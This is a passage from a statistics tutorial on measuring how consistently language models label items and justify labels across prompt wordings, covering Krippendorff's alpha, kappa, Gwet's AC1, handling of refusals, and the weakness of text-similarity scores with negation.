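The mismatches are in the S–N and N–S cells, so *D*ₒ = 4/30 = 0.133. This is one minus the raw agreement.

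*D*ₑ is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the 30, without replacement, differ. There are 30 × 29 = 870 ordered ways to draw two labels, and they differ in 15 × 15 + 15 × 15 = 450 of them, so *D*ₑ = 450/870 = 0.517 and α = 1 − 0.133/0.517 = 0.742.

Fleiss' kappa is 0.733 because its formula is equivalent to putting the first slip back before drawing the second, which makes the expected disagreement exactly 0.5. When no labels are missing, alpha equals κ + (1 − κ)/*n*, where *n* is the total number of labels. The gap is about 0.009 in this example, which has 30 labels. With 500 items and ten wordings, it would be at most 0.0002 for any κ between 0 and 1, so it would make no practical difference which one a researcher reports.

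The chance correction makes a much larger difference. In one of Krippendorff's examples, two observers label ten items 0 or 1 and agree on six. Alpha is only 0.095, because 14 of their 20 labels are 0 and chance alone would produce almost as much agreement. In another example, two observers use five categories and agree on nine of twelve items. Alpha is 0.692, because chance matches are much less likely with five categories.

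### A missing cell

Models sometimes refuse to answer or return something that isn't a valid label. A researcher who uses Fleiss' kappa then has to drop the whole item or fill in the missing label, but Krippendorff's alpha can be computed from the remaining pairs of labels.

Suppose wording C produced no usable label for item 1. The two remaining S labels form two ordered pairs, and after dividing by 2 − 1, item 1 adds 2 to the S–S cell instead of 3. The table now sums to 29, with 14 S and 15 N. *D*ₒ is 4/29, *D*ₑ is 420/812, and alpha is 0.733. Dropping item 1 altogether would give an alpha of 0.711. If an item has only one label left, that label has nothing to pair with and is excluded from the calculation. This happens to one of the 41 labels in Krippendorff's example.

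The method treats a missing label as uninformative, which may be wrong. If C's N on item 9 had been missing instead, the remaining labels on that item would both have been S, and alpha would have risen to 0.867.

### Near misses on an ordered scale

So far every mismatch has counted equally. On a scale from 1 to 10, though, a change from 6 to 7 matters less than a change from 2 to 9. Alpha can reflect this because both *D*ₒ and *D*ₑ can weight each mismatched pair by a distance. Krippendorff gives several distance functions, including these:

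- Nominal: any mismatch counts as 1.
- Ordinal: count the labels in the data that fall between the two ranks, plus half of those at each of the two ranks, and square the result. A step across a crowded part of the scale therefore counts for more.
- Interval: take the difference between the two values and square it.

Suppose the model had rated sarcasm as 1 (none), 2 (mild) or 3 (strong). Items 1 to 4 score 3 under every wording and items 5 to 8 score 1. Item 9 scores 3, 3, 2 and item 10 scores 2, 1, 1. With the nominal distance, *D*ₒ is 4/30, *D*ₑ is 504/870, and alpha is 0.770. With the interval distance, *D*ₒ is unchanged because each mismatch is a single step. *D*ₑ rises to 1,680/870 because most of the differing pairs expected by chance are a 1 and a 3, which have a squared distance of 4. This raises alpha to 0.931.

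If the dissenting ratings on items 9 and 10 had differed from the others by the full distance between 1 and 3, interval alpha would have been 0.742, as in the original grid. With only two values, every disagreement would have a weight of 4, which appears in both *D*ₒ and *D*ₑ and cancels out.

Krippendorff applies the functions to one set of ratings from 1 to 5, with four observers and twelve items. Alpha is 0.743 with the nominal distance, 0.815 with the ordinal and 0.849 with the interval. It increases because three quarters of the disagreement is between neighbouring values. A fourth function, for ratio scales, measures differences relative to the size of the values and gives an alpha of 0.797.

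The choice of distance alone can move a score past a cut-off such as 0.80, so researchers should base it on the meaning of the scale and make it before they see the results. It also limits comparisons between alphas computed with different distances. Barrie and colleagues had a model place British party manifestos on a ten-point ideological scale, scored with the interval distance, and also label them left-wing or right-wing, scored with the nominal distance. A higher alpha for the ten-point task wouldn't necessarily mean that the model was more consistent at it. The software package *krippendorffsalpha* also accepts user-defined distances. A researcher could, for example, count a change from "sarcastic" to "ironic" as half a mismatch, but would have to justify that weight.

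### Prompts as raters, and the 0.80 convention

These coefficients come from human coding, in which several people label the same texts independently. If they agree, the labels probably depend on the texts and the instructions rather than on who read them. Barrie and colleagues treat each prompt variant as a rater and call the variants "partial analogues" of human coders.

Krippendorff describes alpha as applicable wherever two or more methods of generating data are applied to the same objects, so the same calculation works for prompt variants. But the result is harder to interpret than it is with human coders. Two people usually have somewhat different knowledge and habits, so some of their mistakes differ and appear as disagreement. Ten wordings all go to one model, so if it wrongly associates exclamation marks with sarcasm, all ten sets of labels may contain the same error, and alpha will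 be high.

Human coders who share the same interpretive limitations can also reach high reliability without a valid analysis, as Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*. A single model normally has the same limitations under every wording. Marston and colleagues instead use alpha to compare each of 46 models with a human reference coding of 150 synthetic interviews with refugees. An alpha of 0.8 therefore indicates closeness to experts in their study, but not when it is calculated across wordings.

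Interpretations of low agreement scores carry over from human coders to models more easily than interpretations of high scores. Barrie and colleagues list four causes of low scores that apply to both: ambiguous instructions, difficult texts, categories without a stable definition, and limited ability. Researchers can sometimes rule out limited ability in people by checking the coders' competence, and then look for the problem in the instructions or the data. Limited ability is harder to rule out for a model.

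The thresholds come from human coding as well. Following a rule of thumb from Krippendorff's textbook, content analysts usually rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and draw only tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.80. On another widely used scale, published for kappa by Landis and Koch in 1977, values above 0.4 are moderate agreement and values above 0.6 are substantial. The worked grid scores between 0.73 and 0.75 on both coefficients, so it supports only tentative conclusions by the first convention and shows substantial agreement by the second.

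These cut-offs are conventions, not calculated values, and the amount of disagreement they allow varies. An alpha of 0.80 allows about 10% of pairs to differ when there are two equally common labels, and about 18% when there are twelve. Whether either rate is acceptable depends on how the labels are used. A 10% rate might do little harm to an average over thousands of tweets, but it would be worrying if each label decided somebody's benefit claim. Barrie and colleagues use 0.8 as a reference point and say it is not a pass/fail rule, which seems right.

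Alpha is also subject to sampling error. If wording A had produced N for item 10, alpha for the grid would be 0.871. If wording C had produced N for item 1, it would be 0.612. Changing one label in 30 can therefore put the result above both cut-offs or below both. Barrie and colleagues estimate this uncertainty for a set of prompt variants with a bootstrap. They repeatedly draw a new sample from the original items, with repeats allowed, and recalculate alpha each time. For the ten-item grid, this gives a 95% interval from roughly 0.35 to 1. Their study used up to 500 items per task, which is much more informative.

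### One set of answers under several measures

Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, reported several of these measures for the same answers. They asked models which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should save, for example a boy or an elderly man. To check that their results didn't depend on the phrasing, they generated five paraphrases of each prompt and ran them in 14 languages on two Llama 3 models, with the temperature at 0. Those models are now well behind current ones, so the arithmetic is more interesting than the scores.

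| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Items with at least four of five paraphrases in agreement | 75.9% |
| Average pairwise accuracy (equivalent to raw agreement) | 81% |
| Average pairwise F1 score | 78% |
| Average Fleiss' kappa | 0.56 |

(The F1 score is normally a measure of accuracy. Here it treats the answers to one paraphrase as the key for another.)

Jin and colleagues describe the outputs as relatively consistent. Agreement of 81% sounds fairly high, but a kappa of 0.56 is only "moderate" on the 1977 scale they cite and well short of 0.67. The two figures are compatible if chance agreement was around 57%, as it would be if one of the two labels made up about 68% of the answers. These estimates are rough because the 81% and the kappa are both averages over several comparisons.

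The 75.9% should be compared with its own chance baseline. A model that tossed a coin for every answer would give the same answer to at least four of five paraphrases on 37.5% of items. With two possible answers, at least three of five always agree, so the higher consistency that Jin and colleagues report for a three-of-five threshold is informative only if refusals and unusable answers count as a third outcome.

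The paper doesn't report the share of dilemmas with any disagreement, but it can be estimated. If every answer was one of the two options, the 75.9% and 81% figures together imply that all five paraphrases agreed on about 65% of dilemmas, split four to one on another 11%, and split three to two on 24%. The paper could therefore have reported the same answers as an unstable verdict on about 35% of dilemmas. Five coin tosses split three to two twice as often as four to one, so these figures would fit a model that had a settled answer to about 60% of the dilemmas and was equally likely to give either answer on the rest. But three-to-two splits would also be common if two of the paraphrases often shifted the answer in the same direction. A summary score can't distinguish these explanations, but seeing which paraphrases produced which answers would help.

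### Which measure suits which question

For most studies, it makes sense to report raw agreement and alpha, along with an interval around alpha, the number of wordings, the list of labels and the distance function. The share of items with any disagreement is also worth reporting when people will act on individual labels. Cohen's kappa is mainly useful for identifying the wording whose labels differ most from the others.

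| Question | Measure | Worked grid |
|---|---|---|
| How often do two wordings produce the same label for an item? | Raw agreement | 0.867 |
| How many items have a label that depends on the wording, among the wordings tried? | Share of items with any disagreement | 20% |
| How dominant is the most common label for a typical item? | Mean modal share (PC@k) | 0.933 |
| How widely do the labels for an item spread? | Mean entropy | 0.184 bits |
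| How far do two particular wordings agree beyond chance? | Cohen's kappa | 0.8, 0.8 and 0.615 |
| How far do all the wordings agree beyond chance, with the same number of labels for every item? | Fleiss' kappa | 0.733 |
| How far do they agree beyond chance when there are gaps or the scale is ordered? | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.742 |

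## Where label coefficients mislead: lopsided labels, constant answers and missing outputs

The worked grid had as many S labels as N labels. Suppose the model labels ten other pictures under the same three wordings, and nearly all the labels are S:

| Items | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | S | S | S |
| 9–10 | S | S | N |

Two items again have one odd label each, so raw agreement is still 0.867. But alpha drops from 0.742 to −0.036, slightly worse than chance.

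The observed disagreement, *D*ₒ, is still 4/30. But there are now 28 S labels and only 2 N labels, so two labels drawn at random differ in only 2 × 28 × 2 = 112 of the 870 ordered draws. The expected disagreement, *D*ₑ, therefore falls from 0.517 to 0.129, and alpha is 1 − (4/30)/(112/870) = −0.036. Fleiss' kappa falls for the same reason. Its expected agreement, *P*ₑ, is (28/30)² + (2/30)² = 0.876, slightly above the observed agreement of 0.867, so κ is −0.071.

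### The prevalence paradox

Feinstein and Cicchetti pointed out in 1990 that kappa can be low even when raters nearly always agree, if one label is much more common than the other. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, illustrate this with invented data. Two raters who agree on 85 of 100 cases get a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 if they answer "yes" about half the time, but only 0.32 if they answer "yes" 85–90% of the time. In a more extreme case from Gwet (2008), *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, two raters agree on 94.4% of 125 people, yet the two-rater version of Fleiss' kappa is −0.029.

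The raters don't have to be careless for this to happen. Take two raters who each label 95% of items correctly, whichever label is right, and who make their mistakes independently. They agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of items, however rare N is. Gwet's formula for Cohen's kappa then gives the following values:

| Items that are truly N | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | When one rater says N, how often the other does too |
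|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.905 | 0.81 | 90.5% |
| 10% | 0.905 | 0.61 | 66% |
| 1% | 0.905 | 0.14 | 19% |

The last column explains the drop. When only 1% of items are truly N, most of the N labels are mistakes, and independent mistakes seldom fall on the same item. Neither rater would be much help in finding the N items. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* warns that the paradox tends to appear once one outcome accounts for more than 60% of cases. That threshold seems overcautious, since raising the share from 50% to 60% in this example lowers kappa only from 0.810 to 0.804.

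Cicchetti and Feinstein's remedy was to report agreement separately for each label. In the lopsided grid, 26 of the 28 units in the S row of the coincidence matrix are matches, so agreement on S is 0.929. Neither of the 2 units in the N row is a match, so agreement on N is 0. In the balanced grid, agreement is 0.867 on both labels.

Feinstein and Cicchetti also noticed that Cohen's kappa can be higher when raters use a label at different rates, even if they agree no more often. In two of Shankar and Bangdiwala's tables, the raters agree on 60% of cases. Kappa is 0.17 when both raters answer "yes" 60% of the time, but 0.24 when one answers "yes" 75% of the time and the other 45%. Fleiss' kappa, which pools the two raters' proportions, is 0.17 for both tables.

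### Gwet's AC1

Gwet argues that kappa estimates chance agreement badly when one label dominates, and proposes AC1, a coefficient with the same form as kappa but a different *P*ₑ. Gwet assumes that raters guess on some items and are certain about the rest. Two raters then agree by chance only when at least one of them guesses and their labels happen to match.

With two labels, Gwet puts the probability of a match after a guess at 1/2. No one can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet approximates it with 4*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of S. This measures how evenly the labels are spread, from 0 if every label is the same to 1 for an even split. Multiplying it by the 1/2 gives *P*ₑ = 2*p*(1 − *p*).

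In the lopsided grid, *p* is 28/30, so *P*ₑ is 0.124 and AC1 is (0.867 − 0.124)/(1 − 0.124) = 0.848. In the balanced grid, *P*ₑ is 0.5 and AC1 is 0.733, the same as Fleiss' kappa. With two labels, the *P*ₑ for AC1 and the *P*ₑ for Fleiss' kappa always add up to 1, so the coefficients are equal for an even split and differ more as the labels become more lopsided.

AC1 is useful for comparing conditions in which the label proportions differ. *The effects of delayed auditory feedback* used it to test whether listeners agreed equally well about speech errors in several conditions, because the error rates were likely to vary. A similar problem arises when comparing two models if one labels text as sarcastic far more often than the other.

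But the spread of the labels is a poor guide to whether a model is guessing. A model could be certain about every picture in an evenly mixed set, and the formula would still give a guessing probability of 1. If a model answered S whenever it was unsure, the formula would treat it as nearly certain.

AC1 also depends on how many labels the prompts offer, even if the model never uses some of them. The formula for *P*ₑ divides the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the labels by *q* − 1, where *q* is the number of labels offered. If the prompts had offered a "neutral" option that the model never chose, AC1 for the balanced grid would rise from 0.733 to 0.822, and alpha would stay the same.

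AC1 can also miss differences that matter. In one of Shankar and Bangdiwala's tables, two raters agree on 90 positive cases and no negative ones, and in another they agree on 85 positive and 5 negative. Kappa rises from −0.05 in the first table to 0.44 in the second, while AC1 falls from 0.89 to 0.88. According to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, AC1 and kappa values are not comparable, so the 1977 scale on which 0.6 counts as substantial doesn't apply to AC1.

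### When every label is the same

If all 30 labels are S, raw agreement and AC1 are both 1, but alpha is undefined. *ReCal error log entry #1* (2008), a note on an online reliability calculator, at first gave alpha as 1 in this case, on the grounds that zero disagreement leaves nothing to subtract. A colleague pointed out that the formula divides zero by zero, and the developer corrected the software in 2009. The new result puzzled some users, one of whom asked whether "undefined" meant that the coding rules needed work or that the coders had agreed perfectly.

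Undefined values occur in research on models as well, for instance with InternVL2-8B in Chen and colleagues' sarcasm study. A few small changes to the grid show how sensitive alpha is in this region:

| Grid | Raw agreement | Alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 items SSS, 2 items SSN | 0.867 | −0.036 | 0.848 |
| 9 items SSS, 1 item SSN | 0.933 | 0 | 0.929 |
| 10 items SSS | 1 | undefined | 1 |
| 9 items SSS, 1 item NNN | 1 | 1 | 1 |

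If every label is S except for a single N, alpha is exactly 0, whatever the size of the grid. With 500 items and ten wordings, one N among 5,000 labels would leave raw agreement at 0.9996 and alpha at 0.

### Is the low score right?

Researchers have long disputed whether such scores are a fault in alpha. According to *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024), a growing number of authors since 2013 have complained about paradoxes in chance-corrected coefficients, especially Cohen's kappa and alpha.

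Defenders of alpha argue that reliability should show whether labels depend on the items. Krippendorff defines expected disagreement as the disagreement that would occur if labels resulted from chance and not from the properties of the items, and says that alpha is 0 when observers can't tell the items apart. A program that printed "sarcastic" without opening the picture would have perfect raw agreement. If a model labels every picture "sarcastic", its labels give no evidence that it differs from that program.

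*Agreement and Information in the Reliability of Coding* argues that when labels hardly vary, the data provide little information about reliability, much as a small experiment has little statistical power. On this view, a low alpha may reflect a lack of evidence rather than bad coding. In the lopsided grid, for example, adding one picture that gets an N under all three wordings would raise alpha from −0.036 to 0.543. A sample with more pictures likely to be N would therefore be much more informative, although its alpha would describe that sample rather than the original mix.

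Critics reply that a robustness study measures only whether the answers change. Rewording changed the label on two out of ten pictures in each grid, and the model has no effect on the mix of pictures in the dataset. If a model is tested on 1,000 comments of which five are abusive, its alpha will depend heavily on those five.

The critics also have experimental evidence. In *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) had more than 300 people judge online which of several bars was the longest. The researchers had set the lengths themselves, so they knew the right answers. They assumed that people who guessed would agree on the right bar as often as on a wrong one, so they estimated chance agreement as twice the rate of agreement on wrong answers, and true reliability as the remaining agreement. They assembled the judgements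 into 384 sessions of 100 paired ratings, varying the difficulty, the number of categories and the balance of right answers.

| Balance of right answers | True reliability | Raw agreement | AC1 | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 0.550 | 0.688 | 0.592 | 0.374 |
| 99–1 | 0.560 | 0.690 | 0.619 | 0.045 |

Across all the sessions, raw agreement was too high by an average of 13 percentage points, but it tracked true reliability better than any of the corrected coefficients did. AC1 came closest to the true values. It was too low with two categories (0.470 against a true 0.537) and too high with eight (0.664 against 0.578), as its formula would suggest.

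The experiment shows that alpha is a poor estimate of how often people agree for good reasons when the labels are lopsided. It doesn't settle the dispute, because Zhao et al. define reliability as agreement that isn't due to luck, and someone who thinks reliable labels must also distinguish between items would reject that definition. Shankar and Bangdiwala's comparison has a related problem, because they favour coefficients that stay close to raw agreement, and raw agreement itself would score best by that standard.

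The critics seem right about the narrow question of whether rewording changes the labels. Raw agreement answers it directly, and correcting for label proportions only obscures the answer. But most people who want stable labels also want to use them, often to find rare cases. A model that flags abusive comments but never flags the same comment under two wordings is useless for that purpose, even if its raw agreement is 99%. Alpha can reveal this failure when raw agreement doesn't. An undefined alpha should be reported as undefined, because replacing it with 1 would credit the model with a distinction it never made, and replacing it with 0 would suggest that its answers were random.

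### What chance means for one model

Alpha defines chance agreement as the agreement expected if the 28 S labels and 2 N labels were assigned to the pictures at random. A model that ignored the pictures would more likely give them all the same default label, which would produce perfect agreement. Random assignment is still a sensible baseline for testing whether the labels depend on the pictures, but it doesn't estimate how many of the matches happened by chance.

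Zhao and colleagues object that kappa and alpha assume raters guess deliberately and as much as possible, whereas people guess reluctantly, when a task is hard. Gwet's assumption of occasional guessing is closer to how a model behaves, since a model can be almost undecided on some items and sure of the rest. But a model's guesses aren't spread evenly across the labels, and they aren't independent from one wording to the next. If it leans 80–20 towards S on an unclear picture under both wordings, two sampled answers will match 68% of the time instead of 50%. At temperature 0 they will probably always match.

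Researchers can run the same prompt through a model repeatedly to see which items get mixed answers, so they don't have to infer guessing from the label proportions. This is much harder with people, who remember their earlier answers.

### Wordings that are nearly copies

Ten prompts may not amount to ten separate checks, although treating them as raters suggests that they do. Suppose a researcher tests the balanced grid with wordings A, B and C plus seven near-copies of A that all produce A's labels. The near-copies add nothing to what A, B and C had already shown, yet alpha rises from 0.742 to 0.888 because most pairs of wordings now compare A's labels with themselves.

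A paraphrasing model configured to make only mild changes could easily produce a set like this. It helps to check whether any two wordings have identical labels throughout, and to report alpha separately for the more distant wordings. Identical labels don't prove that two wordings are redundant, though, since a consistent model would give the same labels to very different wordings.

### Intervals that cover other wordings

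Researchers usually want to know about all the reasonable wordings, not just the few they tried. *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters* (Gwet, 2008) shows how much the choice of raters can matter. Nine psychologists sorted 40 images into five stages of physical development, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.62. Gwet recalculated agreement for every group of seven, and it ranged from 0.59 to 0.72. The usual confidence intervals don't include this variation because they treat the items as a sample and the raters as fixed.

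Dropping one wording at a time from the balanced grid has a larger effect. Alpha is 0.81 when A or C is dropped and 0.62 when B is dropped. Chen and colleagues' 2,409 images would give a narrow interval for the three wordings they used, but more images would reveal little about a fourth wording.

For a bootstrap interval to cover other wordings, each round has to resample both the items and the wordings, then use the label for each sampled combination. A wording drawn twice shouldn't be compared with itself, because it would always match. The method works poorly with only three wordings. It also assumes that the wordings resemble a random sample of those a researcher might have used, which is doubtful if she picked them by hand.

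Resampling pairs of labels is a mistake because pairs from the same item aren't independent. In the balanced grid, the standard error of raw agreement is 0.062 if we treat the 30 pairs as separate observations, but 0.084 if we treat the ten items that way. Even the larger figure doesn't allow for the choice of wordings.

Resampling individual labels causes a different problem, because a label drawn twice can be paired with itself and count as agreement. Barrie and colleagues describe their intervals for prompt variants as based on resampled items, but according to their appendix, the code resamples individual labels. With ten wordings, self-pairing would hide about a tenth of the disagreement, a fairly small bias. With the three wordings of the balanced grid, it would hide a third, and the average resampled alpha would be roughly 0.82 instead of 0.74.

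Even a correct bootstrap can mislead when the labels are lopsided. If one resamples the items of the lopsided grid, about 11% of the samples contain no N, and alpha is undefined for those. The rest give a 95% interval from about −0.16 to 0. The interval is this narrow only because none of the original ten pictures is labeled N under every wording, and resampling can't add one.

### Refusals and malformed outputs

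Chen and colleagues and Marston and colleagues both chose alpha partly because it tolerates missing labels. That is convenient, but it leaves open whether the missing labels should be ignored. Suppose that under wording C the model had refused to label items 7, 8 and 9 of the balanced grid. There are at least three ways to score the result:

| Treatment of the three refusals | Raw agreement | Alpha |
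|---|---|---|
| Ignore the empty cells | 0.917 | 0.856 |
| Drop the three items | 0.905 | 0.808 |
| Count "refused" as a third label | 0.733 | 0.556 |

The same outputs score above 0.80 or below 0.67, depending on a choice that a paper might not even mention.

Counting refusals as a label can also raise alpha even when the model is no more consistent about sarcasm. If the model had refused one of the SSS pictures in the lopsided grid under all three wordings, alpha would be −0.040 with that picture left out and 0.557 with "refused" as a label.

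How to treat a missing label depends on the question and on why the label is missing. To measure how much wording changes what users get, it makes sense to count refusals as a label, since a user may be refused under one wording and answered under another. To measure whether the model's judgement of sarcasm is stable, it's better to leave refusals out and report how many each wording produced. A malformed answer such as "Label: sarcastic!!" is usually a parsing problem, and a program can recover the label. If the program treats every odd string as a new label, alpha falls for reasons unrelated to judgement, as seems to have happened on two of Barrie and colleagues' tasks.

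Another option is to ask the model again. When a rationale ran too long, Chen and colleagues lowered the word limit in the prompt step by step, and if that failed, they raised the temperature until they got a valid answer. Retrying fills the gaps, but some answers then come from a different prompt or from random sampling, so researchers should also report the number of retries.

Alpha doesn't measure how many outputs were unusable. In Marston and colleagues' comparison of models with human experts, four models have an alpha of 0.899, but 0.0%, 0.2%, 2.0% and 2.1% of their outputs were invalid. Each model coded every interview seven times, and the researchers kept the most common answer before calculating alpha, so an occasional invalid output had little effect on the score.

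### What to report together

Researchers should report raw agreement and alpha alongside the label proportions and missing rate for each wording. The proportions matter because alpha can be low despite high raw agreement when, for example, 93% of the labels are S. Researchers should also explain how the score treats missing outputs and what was resampled to compute the confidence interval. When one label is rare, it helps to report agreement for each label separately.

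*Accuracy of owner-reported diagnoses for dogs enrolled in the Dog Aging Project* similarly compares dog owners' reports with veterinary records, giving the percentage agreement, the numbers of agreements and disagreements, kappa and AC1 for each type of condition. But it seems to apply the same 0.60 benchmark to both coefficients, which is hard to justify.

For the lopsided grid, a report might read, "We tested ten items in three wordings, and no outputs were missing. The labels were 100% S under wordings A and B and 80% S under wording C. Raw agreement was 0.867 (95% interval 0.67 to 1, resampling items only). Agreement was 0.929 on S and 0 on N. Alpha was −0.036 and was undefined in 11% of resamples."

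## Measuring rationale agreement by text similarity

Rationales rarely match word for word, so researchers usually calculate a similarity score for each pair and average the scores over the dataset. This method needs no human coders, which makes it attractive for a grid with thousands of cells.

The car on the garage lift, captioned "Happy Valentine's Day to me", can serve as an example again. Suppose that wording A produces the rationale "The cheerful greeting is at odds with the picture of a car repair." Other wordings might produce these:

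- Paraphrase: "Such a happy message clashes with a photo taken in a garage."
- Negation: "The cheerful greeting is not at odds with the picture of a car repair."
- Different reason: "The greeting is a complaint about the cost of a car repair."

Only the paraphrase gives the same reason as A, so a good measure of rationale agreement should score it highest.

### Word overlap

The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of distinct words they share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two texts combined. A's rationale has 12 distinct words and the paraphrase has 10. They share only "a" and "with", so the combined total is 20 and the similarity is 2/20 = 0.10.

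| Compared with A's rationale | All words | Without function words |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.10 | 0 |
| Negation | 0.92 | 1 |
| Different reason | 0.47 | 0.38 |

The paraphrase scores lowest and the negation highest. Removing function words such as "the" and "with" makes the scores more misleading, because standard lists of these words include "not", and without it the negation looks identical to the original.

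Jaccard similarity can also be computed on sequences of words instead of single words. *Threading the Needle* (2025) does this for explanations, and also uses sequences of parts of speech to measure how similar the grammar is. With two-word sequences, the score for the negation in the example falls to 0.79, but the score for the paraphrase falls to 0. Jaccard similarity is still worth reporting alongside other scores, because it shows how much of a high score might come from repeated wording.

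### BERTScore

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, proposed a measure that gives credit for synonyms. A language model such as BERT first converts each token into a contextual vector, a list of numbers that depends on both the token and the text around it. "Lift" therefore has one vector in a sentence about a garage and another in a sentence about a hotel. The calculation then has four steps:

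1. Calculate the cosine similarity between every token in one text and every token in the other.
2. For each token, keep only its highest similarity to any token in the other text. This is greedy matching, because a token can take the best partner even if another token already has it.
3. Average these maxima over the tokens of the candidate text to get precision (*P*), and over the tokens of the reference text to get recall (*R*).
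4. Combine them as F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

Take "cheerful greeting" as the reference and "a happy message" as the candidate, with invented similarities:

| | a | happy | message |
|---|---|---|---|
| **cheerful** | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| **greeting** | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.78 |

The highest values in the two rows are 0.86 and 0.78, so recall is 0.82. The highest values in the three columns are 0.45, 0.86 and 0.78, so precision is 0.70. F1 is 0.75. Jaccard similarity would be 0 because the phrases have no words in common.

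The terms come from machine translation, where a human translation is the reference. In a comparison of two prompt variants, neither rationale is the reference. Swapping the two rationales only swaps precision and recall, so F1 is the natural choice. A large gap between precision and recall can still be informative because it may mean one rationale covers the other's points and adds more.

Negation has so little effect because the score averages over words, so a single "not" changes it less as the rationale gets longer. A's rationale has 13 words, counting repeats, and the negation has the same 13 plus "not". Suppose that each shared word matches its counterpart at 0.97 and that the best match for "not" is 0.80. Recall is then 0.97, precision is 0.958 and F1 is 0.964. Even if "not" had a similarity of 0 to every word, F1 would be 0.934. A perfect paraphrase in which every word matched a synonym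 at 0.90 would score lower, at 0.90.

Zhang and colleagues also allow rarer words to count for more. Each token is weighted by its inverse document frequency, which is −log of the share of reference texts that contain it. For rationales, this reduces the influence of words that appear in nearly every answer, such as "sarcastic" and "caption". But it also gives less weight to a common word such as "not" and more to a topic word such as "car", which any rationale about this picture is likely to contain. According to the software's documentation page, PyPI's *BERTScore*, the weighting is off by default because it didn't improve results consistently.

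Raw BERTScores tend to fall in a narrow range near the top of the scale, so Zhang and colleagues offer an optional rescaling. For each language and model, they averaged the scores of a million random pairs of web sentences to get a baseline *b*. The rescaled score is (*s* − *b*)/(1 − *b*), where *s* is the raw score. In one example on the documentation page, an F1 of 0.959 becomes 0.759, which implies a baseline of about 0.83. With that model, two unrelated sentences would score about 0.83 on average, and a raw score of 0.85 would become about 0.1 after rescaling.

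The rescaling makes scores easier to read but leaves their order unchanged, so a negation that scores higher than a paraphrase will still do so afterward. With most models, including the default one for English, the software also cuts texts off after 510 tokens, so a conclusion at the end of a long rationale could be left out of the comparison.

Zhang et al. showed that BERTScore agrees well with human ratings of translations and image captions. Every candidate in those tests was meant to express the same content as the reference, and the ratings measured how well it did so. Two rationales for the same label may be equally well written but differ in content, so we can't infer from those tests how well BERTScore distinguishes different reasons.

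### Embedding similarity

Embedding similarity uses one vector for each whole text instead of one per token. For two vectors **u** and **v**, it is

cos(**u**, **v**) = **u** · **v** / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖)

where the numerator is the sum of the products of their matching entries and the denominator is the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), this is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries or more, but the arithmetic is the same.

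Embedding similarity compares whole texts instead of matching individual words, so it can recognise a paraphrase with a different structure. However, its single score doesn't show which part of the text caused a difference. The score also depends on the embedding model, so two studies that use different models are hard to compare even if both report "cosine similarity".

### Negation and unrelated text

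Most embedding models learn what words mean from the contexts they appear in. Opposites appear in similar contexts, and *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) explains the high similarity of pairs such as "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" this way. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) likewise says the usual notion of semantic similarity is based mainly on topic and leaves out negation.

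In longer texts, a negation can affect embedding similarity less than a trivial change in wording. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about a grant programme that differ only in that one has "may be available" and the other "may very well be available". Their embedding similarity is 0.96, and it rises to 0.98 when one of them is negated.

Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, measured how sensitive several scores are to different kinds of damage to a translation. For a popular sentence-embedding model, sensitivity was 0.98 when unrelated text replaced the translation, 0.14 when a negation reversed its meaning, 0.07 for an antonym and 0.01 for a changed number. Embedding similarity therefore detected changes of subject very well but changes of claim poorly.

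Anschütz and colleagues trained the same model further on tens of thousands of negated and paraphrased sentence pairs, which raised its reaction to negation to 0.65 and to antonyms to 0.24. But its reaction to changed numbers barely moved, and it became worse at finding relevant documents. Both versions are old, so it's worth checking whether newer embedding models still have the problem.

Text similarity can rate a reversed instruction as closer to the original than a faithful restatement, partly because of how people write. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) notes that reversing an instruction usually takes a word or two, while restating it faithfully replaces most of the words. In the paper's test sentences, natural reversals had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.72 with the original, and full restatements about 0.06. With seven embedding models in nine configurations, the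 reversal was closer to the original than the restatement was in all 180 comparisons. One production system was designed to raise an alarm when the similarity between an instruction and its rewritten version fell below 0.60. It missed all 56 edits that changed the meaning, including one from "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug", which scored 0.96.

Frias then made the test fairer by comparing reversals with paraphrases that shared about as many words with the original. The two best models scored the paraphrase higher than the reversal 79–90% of the time, where chance is 50%. Embeddings can therefore contain information about negation, but differences in wording usually outweigh it. The test had only ten pairs of each type per task, all short instructions. Frias also tried to correct for shared words by combining embedding similarity with Jaccard similarity. He set this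 method up on one collection of texts and tested it on two others. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on altered and on faithful versions) was 75% on one and 53%, close to chance, on the other, which was written in a separate session.

Negation is likely to cause the most trouble for measuring rationale agreement when the labels differ. A model that reuses the same sentence pattern for "sarcastic" and "non-sarcastic" will produce similarly worded rationales with opposite meanings. When the labels match, such reversals are probably rarer, and the bigger risk is that the model will give different reasons about the same topic.

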